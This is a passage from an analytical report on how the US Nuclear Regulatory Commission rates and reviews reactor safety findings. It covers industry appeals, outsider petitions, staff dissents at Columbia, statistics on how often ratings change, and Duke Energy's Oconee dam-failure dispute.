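The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2019) lists the letter among the papers for a public meeting on 25 September 2019. The agency replied on 6 August 2020, almost a year after Uhle wrote, and Govan reported that the staff would soon begin revising the appeal procedure. They issued the revision in January 2021. The table compares Uhle's requests with the rules that followed.

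| What NEI asked for | What the NRC did |
|---|---|
| Reviewer can reassess the whole case | Kept the three grounds, in almost exactly the words Uhle quoted |
| Appeal to the Executive Director | Kept the decision with the region and headquarters offices, with no further appeal |
| Written brief and presentation in person | Clarified in 2021 that a company can have a public meeting, but only once the NRC accepts its appeal |
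| Rules in a management directive | Kept them in the inspection manual |
| Less control by the official responsible for the rating | Formalised in 2021 which managers must agree to the letters on an appeal |

The NRC granted the industry's least demanding requests. A public meeting is of little use to a company whose appeal the NRC has declined to accept. The formal sign-off may be more useful because it gives the head of the reactor office a say in any refusal.

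The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that Ho Nieh, who received Uhle's letter as director of the reactor office, now chairs the commission. But as of late August, this year's changes to reactor oversight had not extended to the appeal procedure.

### Who should decide

Uhle slightly overstates the case by calling the official who made the rating the sole judge of the appeal, since the head of the reactor office must also agree to the outcome. But this requirement adds little independence, because the office head oversees the division whose director judges whether the review panel has reached consensus. The rules require only one person new to the case, who sits on the appeal panel, and that panel only advises.

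An Executive Director would be further removed from the rating but would still supervise everyone who worked on it. NEI asked for an official senior enough to overrule the region and with no earlier decision to defend, not for a judge or an outside board. The Byron and Braidwood appeal suggests that such an official sometimes sees a case differently.

Another dispute at Byron supports the same point. Inspectors had cited Exelon for the way it changed a programme that sets how often the plant tests its equipment. NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* recounts that the regional office upheld the violation when Exelon appealed. NEI then wrote to the agency in February 2018 and argued its case at a public meeting in March. In July, NRC staff conceded that their position had been wrong and withdrew the violation. The dispute concerned the meaning of guidance, not a risk estimate,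 and was neither an appeal over a colour nor a backfit appeal. Even so, the region did not correct itself, and the company needed a trade association to take the matter further. NEI had a reason to spend months on it because more than 80 percent of the operating fleet used the same kind of programme, but a company with an unusual fault at one plant could not count on that help.

### Whether modelling choices should be open to appeal

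Uhle wants the reviewer to be able to examine any part of the case, and calls this "sua sponte" review. That term normally refers to a judge acting without being asked. Lawyers would call a fresh look at the whole case "de novo" review, and it would reopen every modelling assumption to dispute.

The NRC has a strong case when both sides can cite data for their numbers, as they might for the two estimates of operator error in the pump case. An Executive Director would add a third opinion, and there would be no particular reason to think it closer to the truth. The rule is harder to defend when the staff's number is poor. The NRC requires the staff to document their justification, but the manual does not require it to be sound. A company could argue that a rating made for a very bad reason "lacked justification", which is a permitted ground for appeal, but the official responsible for the rating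 would decide whether to accept that argument.

The fear of endless litigation seems weaker given the number of cases. Gavrilas's ten-year review covers 84 findings. Staff rate about a third of these mainly by flowchart, which leaves five or six a year in which a risk model is likely to matter. Even if all of them reached the Executive Director, the caseload would be small. The larger burden would probably come earlier, at the conference, because both sides would start preparing their evidence with the appeal in mind.

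### Whether delay costs safety

The two sides argued about speed more directly in 2022. On 28 September, NRC staff presented a review of the 17 potentially above-Green findings since 2018, 11 of which had missed the agency's time goal. They gave several causes for the delays, including slow work defining the licensee's shortfall, investigations, novel issues such as cyber security, disagreement over how to read the flowcharts, and the time needed to review licensees' submissions.

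Riti (2022), in *NEI Comments on Significance Determination Process Timeliness*, answered for the industry that accuracy "cannot be sacrificed" for speed. Among findings from the same period, NEI found at least three that ended up no higher than Green after the licensee supplied technical evaluations or other information. If NEI reviewed the same 17, that is about one in six. If the NRC had ignored their evidence, these companies would have faced extra inspection for problems of very low significance. Riti does not say whether the three were among the late cases, so they are stronger evidence for hearing from the licensee than for taking longer.

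NEI supported most of the nine remedies the staff had suggested. It agreed that the early review boards, then optional, could have helped in the six late cases from emergency preparedness, radiation safety and security. The staff rarely use a core damage estimate in those areas, so at least half of the delays probably had little to do with disputes over risk models. The staff hoped that greater use of the preliminary "greater than Green" rating would keep cases moving, but NEI opposed it, and Riti did not think it would save any time.

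Several of NEI's other ideas would have changed how the NRC measured its timeliness more than how it did the work. The staff proposed stopping the clock during investigations and lengthening the goal from 255 days to 280. Riti wanted more reasons for stopping the clock and suggested counting only the findings that staff had expected to finish on time, which would have left out the harder cases. Riti also proposed starting the clock only once the staff had issued their statement of the company's shortfall. In 2016 the Inspector General had criticised a similar practice, in which the clock sometimes started after most of the work was done.

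Riti's best argument is that, in the cases NEI examined, there was no immediate danger while the paperwork continued, because licensees had promptly made interim repairs or taken other precautions. If there were a danger, the NRC could always carry out a special inspection. This is persuasive about the broken equipment but less so about the cause of the failure, which is what the NRC rates and a supplemental inspection examines. The owner of the pump in the invented example repaired it in two days, but if it denies that poor maintenance caused the failure, it has little reason to change how it maintains its other pumps. Riti gives no figures on whether similar faults recurred at plants while their ratings were pending.

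Delay could affect safety before the NRC issues its final rating, but it is a weak argument for keeping appeals narrow, because the extra inspection goes ahead while the company appeals. A broader appeal would take up staff time and might occasionally show that the agency had inspected a plant more than it needed to.

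## The case that outsiders should be able to contest ratings too

The NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute disagree about how easily a company should be able to get a rating lowered. Neither proposes letting anyone argue that a rating is too low. Only a licensee can appeal, and the NRC considers only appeals "to reduce the significance" of a finding. Earlier in the process, the NRC invites only the licensee to answer the preliminary letter with new evidence. Staff must respond to that evidence in the final letter, but they have no duty to respond to evidence from a plant's neighbours or an advocacy group.

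Critics argue that letting only companies contest ratings pushes the ratings down. Suppose NRC staff rate 20 findings and make four honest mistakes, two too high and two too low. The companies contest the two high ratings and the NRC corrects them, but nobody contests the two low ones. The two remaining errors both favour the companies, even though the staff were unbiased.

The argument assumes that preliminary ratings err equally in both directions. If analysts fill gaps with cautious assumptions until the company supplies data, preliminary ratings will tend to be too high, and the company's evidence will remove a bias instead of adding one. Independent audits would have been the natural way to check whether this happens, but the NRC, which required them, could not document them when its Inspector General asked.

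### Two complaints about low ratings

Two findings at the Peach Bottom plant prompted Three Mile Island Alert's *Confusing Report Card*, a commentary from a Pennsylvania watchdog group. The NRC had rated a stuck-open check valve in a cooling-water system Green, although the problem dated back to 2016. It proposed White for a fault with a reactor protection power supply that lasted only hours. "If anything, the crayon selections should be reversed," the group wrote. It also objected that the NRC had analysed the valve as if nothing else would fail at the same time. (The group says the valve nearly halved the cooling flow, but by its own figures the flow fell from 5,000 gallons a minute to 3,300, which is about a third.)

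The NRC's method probably explains much of the difference. According to the NRC, the White case began when an operator followed an unsuitable procedure. Unit 2 shut down and lost its normal means of shedding heat, and emergency cooling systems took over. Because analysts leave out exposure time when a shortfall causes an event, a mistake lasting a few hours can be rated as more serious than a valve that was stuck for years but never needed.

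Three Mile Island Alert's point about other failures is better. Under the NRC's own rules, a risk calculation assumes that other equipment has its ordinary chance of failing, and almost any single fault looks harmless if everything else is sure to work. A company with an equally pointed objection to a preliminary White finding could make the staff answer it in writing, but the group had no such right.

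The other complaint is about the lowest ratings. CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results* carried an Associated Press account of a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. From 2000 to 2012 the NRC recorded 153.6 lower-level violations per reactor in its western region and 57.1 in the Southeast. The GAO doubted that the plants differed that much and thought staff were interpreting the rules differently. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists who had once trained NRC staff, said that tolerating minor problems meant "setting the stage for major safety problems down the road".

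These figures show inconsistency but don't prove leniency, since the western inspectors may have been too strict. Higher-level violations varied less between regions, which the NRC attributed to deeper review. But that review begins only after someone at the NRC suspects that a problem is above Green, and outsiders have no formal way to trigger it.

### What an outsider can do

Outsiders can attend a regulatory conference but cannot take part in the discussion of the rating. RadWaste Monitor covered a conference on a later finding about workers' radiation exposure at the Columbia Generating Station in Washington state, where the owner could argue that the incident was less serious than the NRC's preliminary White rating. The same article included a man's account that his health had deteriorated and that the company had discouraged follow-up checks. Someone in his position can take an allegation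 to the NRC but has no place on the conference agenda.

The main formal route is an enforcement petition, called a 2.206 petition after the regulation that allows it. Under the NRC's *Desktop Guide* (2021), any person can ask the agency to start proceedings to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The petitioner writes to the Executive Director for Operations, names the licensee and the action wanted, and supplies evidence. A board of managers and specialists decides whether to accept the petition. If it does, the director of the responsible office issues a decision, which the commissioners can review.

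Petitions are a poor way to contest a finding's colour because they ask the NRC to act against a company, not to review a rating. Ellen Ginsberg, then the Nuclear Energy Institute's general counsel, defended the petition system before the commissioners in February 2018. She said petitions are not meant to start a review of issues the NRC has already "reviewed and addressed through other processes" (Ginsberg, 2018, *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*). A finding with a final rating has just been through such a process. Petitions are also slow. The time goals Ginsberg listed add up to 255 days plus a comment period, and the NRC's goal for the entire rating process is also 255 days.

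According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017), the agency issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions it received in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Ginsberg replied that an order is the most extreme remedy and so a bad measure of success. By Ginsberg's figures, the NRC had granted at least part of 95 of the 412 petitions filed since 1975 and had acted on the subject of another 51 while denying them, 35 percent in all. These figures are a fair defence of petitions as a way to raise safety concerns, but they do not show whether any petition changed a rating.

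Some petitioners told the auditors that the staff who made a decision also reviewed challenges to it. Two years later, Uhle made nearly the same complaint about the companies' appeals. Petitioners who lose cannot appeal. Lochbaum had already raised this gap by the time the NRC issued *Your March 31, 2000, Comments on the 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Process* (2000).

Seven of the NRC's own electrical engineers used the petition route as private citizens, asking the agency to enforce its rules or shut plants down, according to Fairewinds' *2.206 "Put Up or Shut Down" Petition*. Lochbaum asked "why should any member of the public trust the NRC" if its own engineers did not trust it to act.

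Outsiders can also complain to the Inspector General about the staff's conduct. Lochbaum (2016) found in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspector General* that members of the public made 24.6 percent of these complaints between 1996 and 2015, while industry representatives made 3.7 percent. Lochbaum thought the industry probably had other places to take its grievances. This is consistent with the critics' view, but the Inspector General investigates wrongdoing and does not re-rate findings.

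### What dissenting staff can do

NRC employees can contest ratings internally. If they think a shortfall screened as minor should be Green, or that one screened as Green needs a fuller evaluation, the question goes to the early review board under current rules. The director of the Division of Reactor Oversight must then approve any change.

An employee who disagrees with a decision already made can file a differing professional opinion, a formal written dissent. A panel investigates and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can then appeal to the Executive Director for Operations. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked for the same step for companies contesting ratings but did not get it.

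Dissenters do not always want stricter treatment. According to an article in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* series, an employee objected to five violations inspectors had recorded at the Cooper plant in Nebraska, arguing that no requirement applied. The article's subtitle compares the violations to molehills, so the Union, a critic of the NRC, does not always favour the harsher outcome either.

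### The Columbia dissent

On 9 November 2016 Energy Northwest, which owns the Columbia plant, sent a container of radioactive waste by road to a disposal site. The shipping papers listed the radiation at the container's surface as 11.8 rem (a unit of radiation dose) an hour. Staff at the site measured 30 on one side and 90 on the other, and sent it back the same day. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station* (2019) reports that the level three metres from the unshielded waste was 2.1 rem an hour, above the limit of 1. The agency rated the finding White using its qualitative criteria, and the plant moved to Column 2 in early 2017.

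The later dispute was over whether Energy Northwest had done enough for the NRC to close the finding and return the plant to routine inspection. Nobody challenged the White rating itself. To close the finding, inspectors had to be satisfied that the company understood the causes. The ninth and final version of the company's analysis defined the problem as the shipment itself, so that it had lasted only for the journey there and back, and blamed a single root cause, a lack of "organizational alignment" among managers. The inspectors accepted this, and the NRC closed the finding on 30 January 2018.

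Six days later an NRC employee filed a dissent arguing that the inspection report did not support the decision. Lochbaum's *Obstruction of Injustice* (2018) reports that the dissenter gave 24 specific reasons and that the panel upheld 20 of them.

The NRC panel objected mainly that the problem had been defined too narrowly. The company's own audits had found weaknesses in how it handled and shipped radioactive waste over the previous two years, and its repairs had not worked. The panel could not see how an analysis limited to one day's journey would uncover the causes of these problems. Interviewees told the panel that the company's written analysis was "grossly inadequate". The inspectors had accepted it anyway, relying partly on conversations with company staff, and had mentioned little of this in their report. Inspectors on a related security inspection had similar doubts and got the company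 to rewrite its analysis.

The panel rejected some of the objections. For example, it thought the company had looked widely enough for the same management weakness in other departments. It then offered the NRC a choice between reopening the White finding and revising the report to explain why closing it was acceptable.

Lochbaum called the affair "truly appalling" and wrote that the panel had agreed the NRC acted improperly. The panel was more guarded. It said the inspection's objectives "may not have been met" and left open the possibility that a better explanation would be enough. Lochbaum also misquotes the panel as writing that the inspection report "does not discuss" the company's corrective actions, when the panel wrote that the report discusses them in too little detail.

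The regional administrator, whose own staff had carried out the inspection, decided the case on 31 January 2019, almost a year after the dissent. The administrator concluded that the staff had been thorough and had closed the finding properly, but that their report gave too little detail for an independent reader to see why. The dissenter appealed, and the Executive Director upheld the decision in September. The NRC reissued the report on 29 October 2019.

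The new version answers part of the panel's criticism. It explains that the inspectors read all nine versions and two earlier company studies, one of which covered eight previous shipping incidents. The inspectors accepted that the legal violation lasted only as long as the journey, but they checked the earlier versions and found that the company had traced its errors back to 2015. They also confirmed that it was tracking the repairs from every version. This is a reasonable defence of the decision, although the NRC published it 21 months late and did not require the company to rewrite an analysis that people involved in the inspections thought poor.

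The finding stayed White and closed, and the plant stayed in Column 1. Energy Northwest was more successful in a smaller dispute from the same event. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station* (2017) reports that the company wrote to the agency on 9 May 2017, and that by 7 August the agency had revised one of the lesser violations and reissued the report. A single low-level violation is much easier to reconsider than a whole inspection, so favouritism does not explain all of the gap between three months and 21 months.

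Lochbaum describes a similar result at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. In 2017 a panel agreed with 18 of a dissenter's concerns, which was most of them, about letting a reactor run with a broken backup generator, but still concluded that the NRC had been right to allow it.

More staff dissents may become public. On 18 September 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray sent the NRC a letter asking for every staff dissent on its current overhaul, including the changes to reactor oversight, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

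### How well the replies hold up

An appeal panel is allowed to raise a rating as well as lower it, which is one reply to the critics, but a company has no reason to appeal a rating that is too low, so the panel will rarely see one. Uhle's search found no appeal that had changed a rating in either direction. The procedure also does not forbid raising a preliminary rating before it becomes final, but Uhle, Riti and the critics cite no case of this, so the power to raise ratings seems untested.

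The reply that the NRC publishes its reasons is better supported by the record. Outsiders can use its final letters and inspection reports to check much of the reasoning, as Three Mile Island Alert did. But at Columbia, the regional administrator conceded that the published reasons left out information the decision depended on, and the fuller account appeared only because an employee objected. In its letters on security findings, the NRC says only that they are "greater than Green".

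The strength of the objection about delay depends on what outsiders could appeal. Like a company's appeal, an outsider's would not hold up the extra inspection triggered by the original colour, but it would take staff time. Some NRC staff told the Inspector General's auditors that they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. If an appeal took twice that, and outsiders appealed all of the roughly eight findings above Green in a typical year, the appeals would take about 2,500 hours, or roughly a fifth of the time staff charged to rating work in 2014. Allowing appeals of lower-level violations could take far more time, since there were about 830 of these a year, based on figures in the Government Accountability Office's study.

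An easier change would be to accept outside evidence during the 40 days that a company already gets to answer a preliminary rating, and to require staff to address that evidence in the final letter. Outsiders would still lack most of the plant's data, but they could point to an assumption that looked wrong, and the schedule would barely change. The new choice call makes this harder, because there is no response period if the company accepts the rating over the phone.

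## How often NRC ratings change

In the available counts, final ratings hardly ever change and preliminary ratings change occasionally. The main count for each stage comes from NEI, which has an interest in the results because it wants wider grounds for appeal and more weight given to licensees' evidence. Both counts cover very few cases.

### Final ratings

In 2019 Uhle searched the NRC's public document system and found records of 12 appeals going back to 1999. Uhle found the agency's decisions on ten of them, and none changed a finding's colour. The NRC accepted five of the ten for review on the merits, all before it rewrote the rules in January 2008, and rejected them all. It declined to review the later five because they did not meet its criteria for an appeal.

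Uhle could see only public records, and the NRC keeps much of its correspondence about security findings private, so the list may be incomplete. It is consistent with the NRC's own annual assessments, in which staff grade the oversight programme against set measures. These used to include a count of appeals and an audit of selected ratings. The table combines the NRC's figures for 2010 with those in its *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics* for 2012 and 2013.

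| Year | Findings above Green | Appeals | Ratings the staff audited | Audited ratings judged repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 14 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2012 | 27 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2013 | 22 | 0 | 12 | 11 |

For later years, the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* lists final colours by region. The findings above Green add up to 21 in 2014, 17 in 2015, 6 in 2016, 15 in 2017 and 3 in 2018. Of these 62, 46 were White and four were Yellow. The other 12 were security findings whose colour the agency does not publish, and none was Red. (The totals leave out 63 security findings from 2014 to 2016 that the NRC lists separately without a colour.)

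Together, the two sets of figures cover 125 findings above Green in eight years. Uhle's list includes at most seven appeals from after January 2008, counting the two without a known decision. Even if all seven fell within those eight years, companies appealed fewer than 6 percent of the ratings they could have appealed. The true share is probably lower, because the total leaves out findings from 2008, 2009 and 2011.

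The formal appeal also does not cover Green findings, which made up roughly 98 percent of the 3,293 findings the NRC recorded from 2014 to 2018. Neither Uhle nor the scorecards count the letters in which licensees dispute Green findings.

Uhle's count ends in August 2019. The NRC has revised the appeal procedure twice since then without widening the grounds, so an appeal probably has little more chance of success than before. The newer scorecards cannot confirm this. The NRC's list for 2023 has 17 measures, including how quickly the staff settle ratings and how repeatable the results are, but it does not count appeals or record how often a preliminary colour changes. Aird (2026) again reports on 17 measures in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*. The programme fell short on five, which concerned staffing, unfinished inspections and late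 inspection reports.

### What ten appeals can show

If every appeal has the same chance of success, p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is (1 − p)^10. If one appeal in ten succeeded, ten straight failures would happen about 35 percent of the time, so Uhle's result would be unremarkable. If one in four succeeded, they would happen about 5.6 percent of the time. Statisticians often use 5 percent as the cutoff, which corresponds here to a success rate of 26 percent, so the record is compatible with a rate as high as roughly one in four. It is hard to reconcile with a rate of one in two, under which ten straight failures would happen about once in a thousand tries.

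Even this overstates the strength of the sample, because the NRC considered the merits of only five appeals, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent. The two undecided or untraced appeals add a little more uncertainty. If both had succeeded, the rate would be two in 12, though a company that had won would probably have told its trade association.

The same ten cases are better evidence of whether the NRC will hear an appeal at all. It accepted all five before January 2008 and none of the five afterwards. If it had been equally strict throughout, the chance of five acceptances and five refusals falling in that order would be 1 in 252. The tighter rules are the obvious explanation, but the later appeals may also have been weaker, and the earlier ones may not all be independent, since Duke appealed the same Oconee rating twice.

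### Preliminary ratings

Riti reported at least three findings that ended no higher than Green after the NRC saw the licensee's evidence. Three is about 18 percent of the 17 potentially above-Green findings that NRC staff counted from 2018 to September 2022. With the same 5 percent cut-off at each end, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percent.

That assumes NEI and the NRC counted the same findings, and 17 looks low for the period. Gavrilas's review covers 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. The status report accounts for 41 of them by the end of 2018, which leaves 43 for the next six years, or about seven a year. At that pace, about 30 findings would have ended above Green between the start of 2018 and September 2022. Adding the three that dropped out gives about 33, and three out of 33 is about 9 percent.

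This check is rough because the findings may be concentrated in later years, and the sources may count a fault that affects several reactors differently. The NRC's scorecard for 2012 lists 27 findings above Green in one place and 30 in another. A reasonable estimate is that between one in eleven and one in six preliminary cases ended at Green or below, though the true share could be well above or below that range.

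| What was counted | Cases | Changed | True rates compatible with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals with a known decision, 1999 to August 2019 | 10 | 0 | Up to 26% |
| Appeals heard on the merits | 5 | 0 | Up to 45% |
| Potential above-Green findings, 2018 to September 2022, if NEI and the NRC counted the same ones | 17 | At least 3 | About 5% to 40% |

Riti's count also omits smaller reductions, such as a drop from Yellow to White, because it covers only findings that fell to Green or disappeared. It does not show whether the staff raised any ratings. Riti names no plants, so readers cannot tell from the letter what evidence changed the staff's minds.

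Future figures will be harder to compare with these because the choice call lets a company accept a rating by phone without receiving a preliminary letter. In NEI's period, the staff sent 17 preliminary letters and changed three ratings, or 18 percent. If seven of the other 14 companies had accepted by phone, the staff would have sent ten letters and still changed three ratings, raising the rate to 30 percent with no difference in how well they rated findings.

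### Why a low rate does not show that ratings are right

No company appealed in 2013, but the NRC staff's audit that year found a rating they could not call repeatable. The finding involved a fault that had set off an event at a plant, and staff members disagreed about how to apply the guidance for such cases. The audit does not show whether the rating was too high or too low.

The audits are weak evidence in the other direction too. Auditors checked whether the documents supported the colour, which tests consistency more than accuracy. The programme met its 90 percent target with 11 out of 12, or 92 percent. In 2010 and 2012, the staff audited only eight ratings each year, so a single failure would have lowered the result to 87.5 percent and missed the target. The Inspector General later found that the NRC had no record of the audits it claimed for 2015.

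NRC staff were less confident than the audit scores suggest. In the 2012 internal survey, 71 percent agreed that results were consistent and repeatable, although that year's audit gave a perfect score. The share who thought managers used the process correctly to make risk-informed decisions fell from 79 percent in 2010 to 68 percent in 2012. Some who did not agree may have had no firm view, since the survey offers five possible answers to each question, according to the NRC's *ROP Program Evaluations and Stakeholder Feedback*.

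People outside the agency were more critical. Brown (2008), in *Reactor Oversight Process Annual Self-Assessment Performance Metrics*, reports that the rating process missed one target for 2007, which was to respond to problems at plants in an objective and understandable way. Brown attributes this to outsiders' views, which had been consistently negative for seven years. Only seven organisations or individuals answered that year's request for comments, and four of them were utilities or their representatives.

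The NRC nevertheless treated the absence of successful appeals as a good sign. Its scorecards counted them under the heading "SDP Outcomes Are Risk-Informed and Accepted by Stakeholders" (SDP stands for Significance Determination Process). In 2010 and 2012 the target was zero, so managers who granted an appeal would have made their own programme miss it. By 2013 the staff had relaxed the target to fewer than three, but the measure still counted only successful appeals, so the agency could meet it by rejecting every appeal.

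Companies have several reasons to leave a rating alone even when they think it is wrong. An appeal takes staff time, keeps the finding in the news, and can end in a higher colour. Three-quarters of the findings above Green from 2014 to 2018 were White, which brings modest extra inspection. Companies also seldom appeal even when their reactors get extra attention for long periods. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) counted 20 reactors that had spent at least 40 percent of the system's first decade in what it called the NRC's "penalty box". Uhle's list covers every plant in the country over twice that time and has 12 appeals.

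The narrow grounds for appeal also keep most disputes over modelling assumptions out of the count, however good the company's case. An appeal rate near zero could therefore mean that nearly all the ratings are correct, or that many are wrong for reasons that companies can't appeal on.

Other disagreements end before there is a rating to change. A company that produces a convincing test record while analysts are still working out the preliminary colour may get a lower preliminary rating or none at all. The NRC can drop minor disputes even earlier. It already had a process for setting aside questions of very low significance when it was unclear what a plant's licence required, and Aird describes how the staff have extended it to unresolved questions about a plant's design and about the regulations themselves.

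### Why a high rate does not show that ratings are wrong

The NRC issues a preliminary rating before it has heard the licensee's full case, so some of these ratings should change. In the invented pump example, the preliminary Yellow was reasonable until the owner produced the log that made the finding White. The conference is meant to bring out such evidence, so the change was not a staff error.

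A high rate of changes would be more worrying if the inspectors could have obtained the log themselves, or if the staff had simply given way to a company with more analysts. It could also mean that the staff start with cautious assumptions and expect companies to correct them. That would be harmless where companies respond, but a company that accepted a White by phone to save effort would keep a rating that the same evidence might have lowered. Neither a count of changes alone nor Riti's three unnamed cases can be used to distinguish between these explanations.

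Independent analysts could test the ratings directly by re-rating a random sample, including findings that nobody contested. This would be slow because only about eight findings a year are rated above Green. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one rating in 20 was wrong, the analysts would need to re-rate 59 findings and find no errors. That would take every finding above Green for about seven years.

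A check for ratings that are too low would be much quicker, because it would sample Green findings, and the NRC recorded 381 of those in 2018 alone. Inspectors have written fewer since, and the higher bar for "more than minor" will reduce the number again, but a year would probably still produce more than the 59 needed for the sample.

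## Cases in which the risk estimate was disputed

Duke Energy's dispute over Oconee from 2006 to 2007 is the best-documented dispute over a risk estimate, and it may have prompted the tighter appeal rules of 2008. Duke persuaded the NRC on the point it had spent the most effort on, but the estimated risk went up because the NRC staff found an error in Duke's figure for how often a large dam fails.

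### A hole in a flood wall

Oconee's three reactors stand about 11 miles downstream of Duke's Jocassee Dam, a 385-foot embankment of earth and rock. A flood from the dam could disable the normal emergency systems of all three reactors at once. The last defence would be the Standby Shutdown Facility, a separate building with equipment that can keep the reactors in a safe condition for 72 hours. Duke did not originally protect this building against floods from outside the plant. In a 1983 study, it estimated that a dam failure would put 4.71 feet of water in the yard, and in 1988 it voluntarily added walls about five feet high around the entrances.

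On 13 August 2003, workers ran temporary power cables through an access opening, about 4.5 by 7.25 inches, in the flood barrier. The opening's cover stayed off until 3 August 2005. The NRC blamed a cable-pulling procedure that did not mention flood barriers, so nobody had assessed the added risk.

The bottom edge of the opening was 4.71 feet above the ground, 3.5 inches below the top of the wall. The opening made a difference only if a flood peaked within those 3.5 inches, because lower water would not have reached it and water deeper than five feet would have come over the wall anyway.

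### The two estimates in 2006

The review panel proposed White in August 2006, mainly on qualitative grounds. Duke replied in writing instead of attending a conference, and the NRC issued a final White on 22 November with a calculation attached. *Oconee Nuclear Station Standby Shutdown Facility (SSF) Flood Barrier Breach Violation*, a set of NRC staff slides from the following year, gives the two parts of that calculation. Random failure of the dam, meaning a collapse not caused by an earthquake or storm, contributed 1.84 in a million a year. Earthquakes contributed 1.44 in a million, for a total delta-CDF of 3.28 in a million.

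Duke's own estimate was 1.2 in a million, which also fell in the White range. Hamilton (2006), Duke's site vice president, therefore had to argue in *Appeal of the Final Significance Determination for a White Finding* that even this estimate was too high.

Earthquakes accounted for about 0.5 of Duke's estimate of 1.2 in a million, and Hamilton thought the model understated the dam's strength. If the dam were 12 percent stronger than modeled, the earthquake part would fall by about 60 percent, and if it were 33 percent stronger, by a factor of five. The total would then be roughly 0.9 or 0.8 in a million, either of which is Green. Duke had already hired a contractor to work out the dam's real strength.

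Hamilton's other argument was that nobody knew enough about flood depths to assign a share of floods to the 3.5-inch band, as NRC staff had done. Duke's risk model assumed that the wall would keep out 80 percent of floods and that the other 20 percent would come over the top. The company's analysts had chosen this split by judgement, after a 1992 study that Duke carried out for the federal energy regulator put the water at 12.5 to 16.8 feet deep, much deeper than the 1983 study had. NRC staff then interpolated linearly and put the band's share at 7.25 percent.

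The NRC staff agreed with Hamilton that the 80 percent had no technical basis. But this does not support Duke's conclusion that the hole caused no measurable increase in risk. If nobody knows how flood depths are distributed, the band might contain far fewer than 7.25 percent of them or far more. Duke's 1983 study predicted water exactly as deep as the bottom of the hole, so if it underestimated the depth even slightly, water would have entered the building.

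Duke also denied that it had fallen short. The NRC had never required Oconee to withstand a dam failure, and a company panel had ranked the flood barrier as having low safety significance, which exempted it from the risk assessment that the NRC said was missing. Hamilton cited the industry's ranking tests, one of which is whether losing an item would at least double the plant's core damage frequency, then 82 in a million. The hole increased that frequency by far less. But the panel had not considered the access cover when it ranked the barrier in 1999, and it had raised the barrier to high significance in October 2005, which weakened Duke's argument. Hamilton called the later change conservative.

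An appeal panel convened on 9 January 2007. Duke sent it the contractor's finished earthquake study with Hamilton (2007), *Seismic Fragility Study*, on 5 February. The panel upheld the White rating on 1 March.

### The second appeal

After Duke appealed again on 3 May, a new NRC team reviewed the finished earthquake study. The team did not endorse all of the contractor's conclusions, but it accepted that earthquakes were so unlikely to break the dam that it could leave them out of the risk estimate.

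With the NRC's original numbers, leaving them out lowered the risk estimate by 1.44 in a million to 1.84 in a million, which was still White. With Duke's numbers, the estimate fell to about 0.7 in a million, which was Green. The rating now depended on the risk of random dam failure.

NRC staff found an error in Duke's estimate of how often dams like Jocassee fail. According to *Oconee Irony* (Lochbaum, 2014), Duke had divided three failures of such dams by 220,080 dam-years (a dam-year is one dam standing for one year), which gave 1.4 failures per 100,000 dam-years. But the 220,080 dam-years covered dams of every type. When the staff used the same type of dam for both figures, the rate rose more than tenfold, to 19.2 per 100,000 by Lochbaum's account. *NRC Relicensing Crisis at Oconee Nuclear Station* (Mitman, 2021) gives 18, citing the NRC's decision. Mitman is a former NRC risk analyst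 who was writing for environmental groups opposed to extending Oconee's licences.

The reassessment team estimated the increase in core damage frequency (delta-CDF) at 8.22 in a million. This was two and a half times the estimate Duke had appealed, and 1.8 in a million below the threshold for a Yellow finding. On 20 November 2007 the NRC kept the rating at White.

### Counting dam failures

*Generic Failure Rate Evaluation for Jocassee Dam* (Vail, Ferrante and Mitman, 2010) gives the NRC analysts' full estimate of the dam's failure rate. It starts with 13 failures of American dams that contained rockfill, as Jocassee does. It leaves out dams that failed during construction or within a few years of it, because Jocassee had stood since the early 1970s. Six failures remained over 21,490 dam-years from 1900 to 2005, a rate of 28 failures per 100,000 dam-years.

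The analysts' count of six failures depended on several debatable choices. They added Taum Sauk, a Missouri reservoir that overflowed in 2005 after too much water was pumped in, although the failure database did not list it. They also kept Dresser No. 4, which held back mining waste, though builders may hold such dams to lower standards. They left out Montana's Frenchman Dam, which failed in 1952, a year after its completion. Other Nuclear Regulatory Commission slides had treated Frenchman as one of only two relevant catastrophic failures. Adding or removing one failure changes the rate by almost 5 in 100,000, more than three times Duke's estimate.

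The analysts also checked the result with a Bayesian calculation, which adjusts a general estimate using specific evidence. They began with the record of all large American dams, 84 failures in 260,960 dam-years, but gave it little weight, equivalent to 0.83 failures in 2,589 dam-years. Adding the rockfill record, with its six failures, gives 6.83 failures in 24,079 dam-years, again 28 per 100,000. They put the likely range at 13 to 48 per 100,000.

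Even the low end of that range is ten times Duke's figure, so the company's number was a mistake rather than one of several reasonable estimates. But the same data cannot show how likely Jocassee itself is to fail. Duke argued that its dam was well designed, carefully built and regularly inspected. The databases contain too little about the quality and upkeep of the dams that failed, so Vail and colleagues could not say whether Jocassee's failure rate should be higher or lower than average.

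Duke's low figures originated in a 1984 risk study of Oconee, which excluded storms and earthquakes, along with some kinds of internal erosion and spillway damage that its analysts thought could not happen at Jocassee. The NRC staff argued in a draft notice, attached to Philip (2010), *Draft IN on Dam Failure Rates*, that these exclusions removed most of the ways dams have failed. The staff doubted that historical data could justify a general failure rate much below 10 in 100,000.

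### What the dam figure does to the colour

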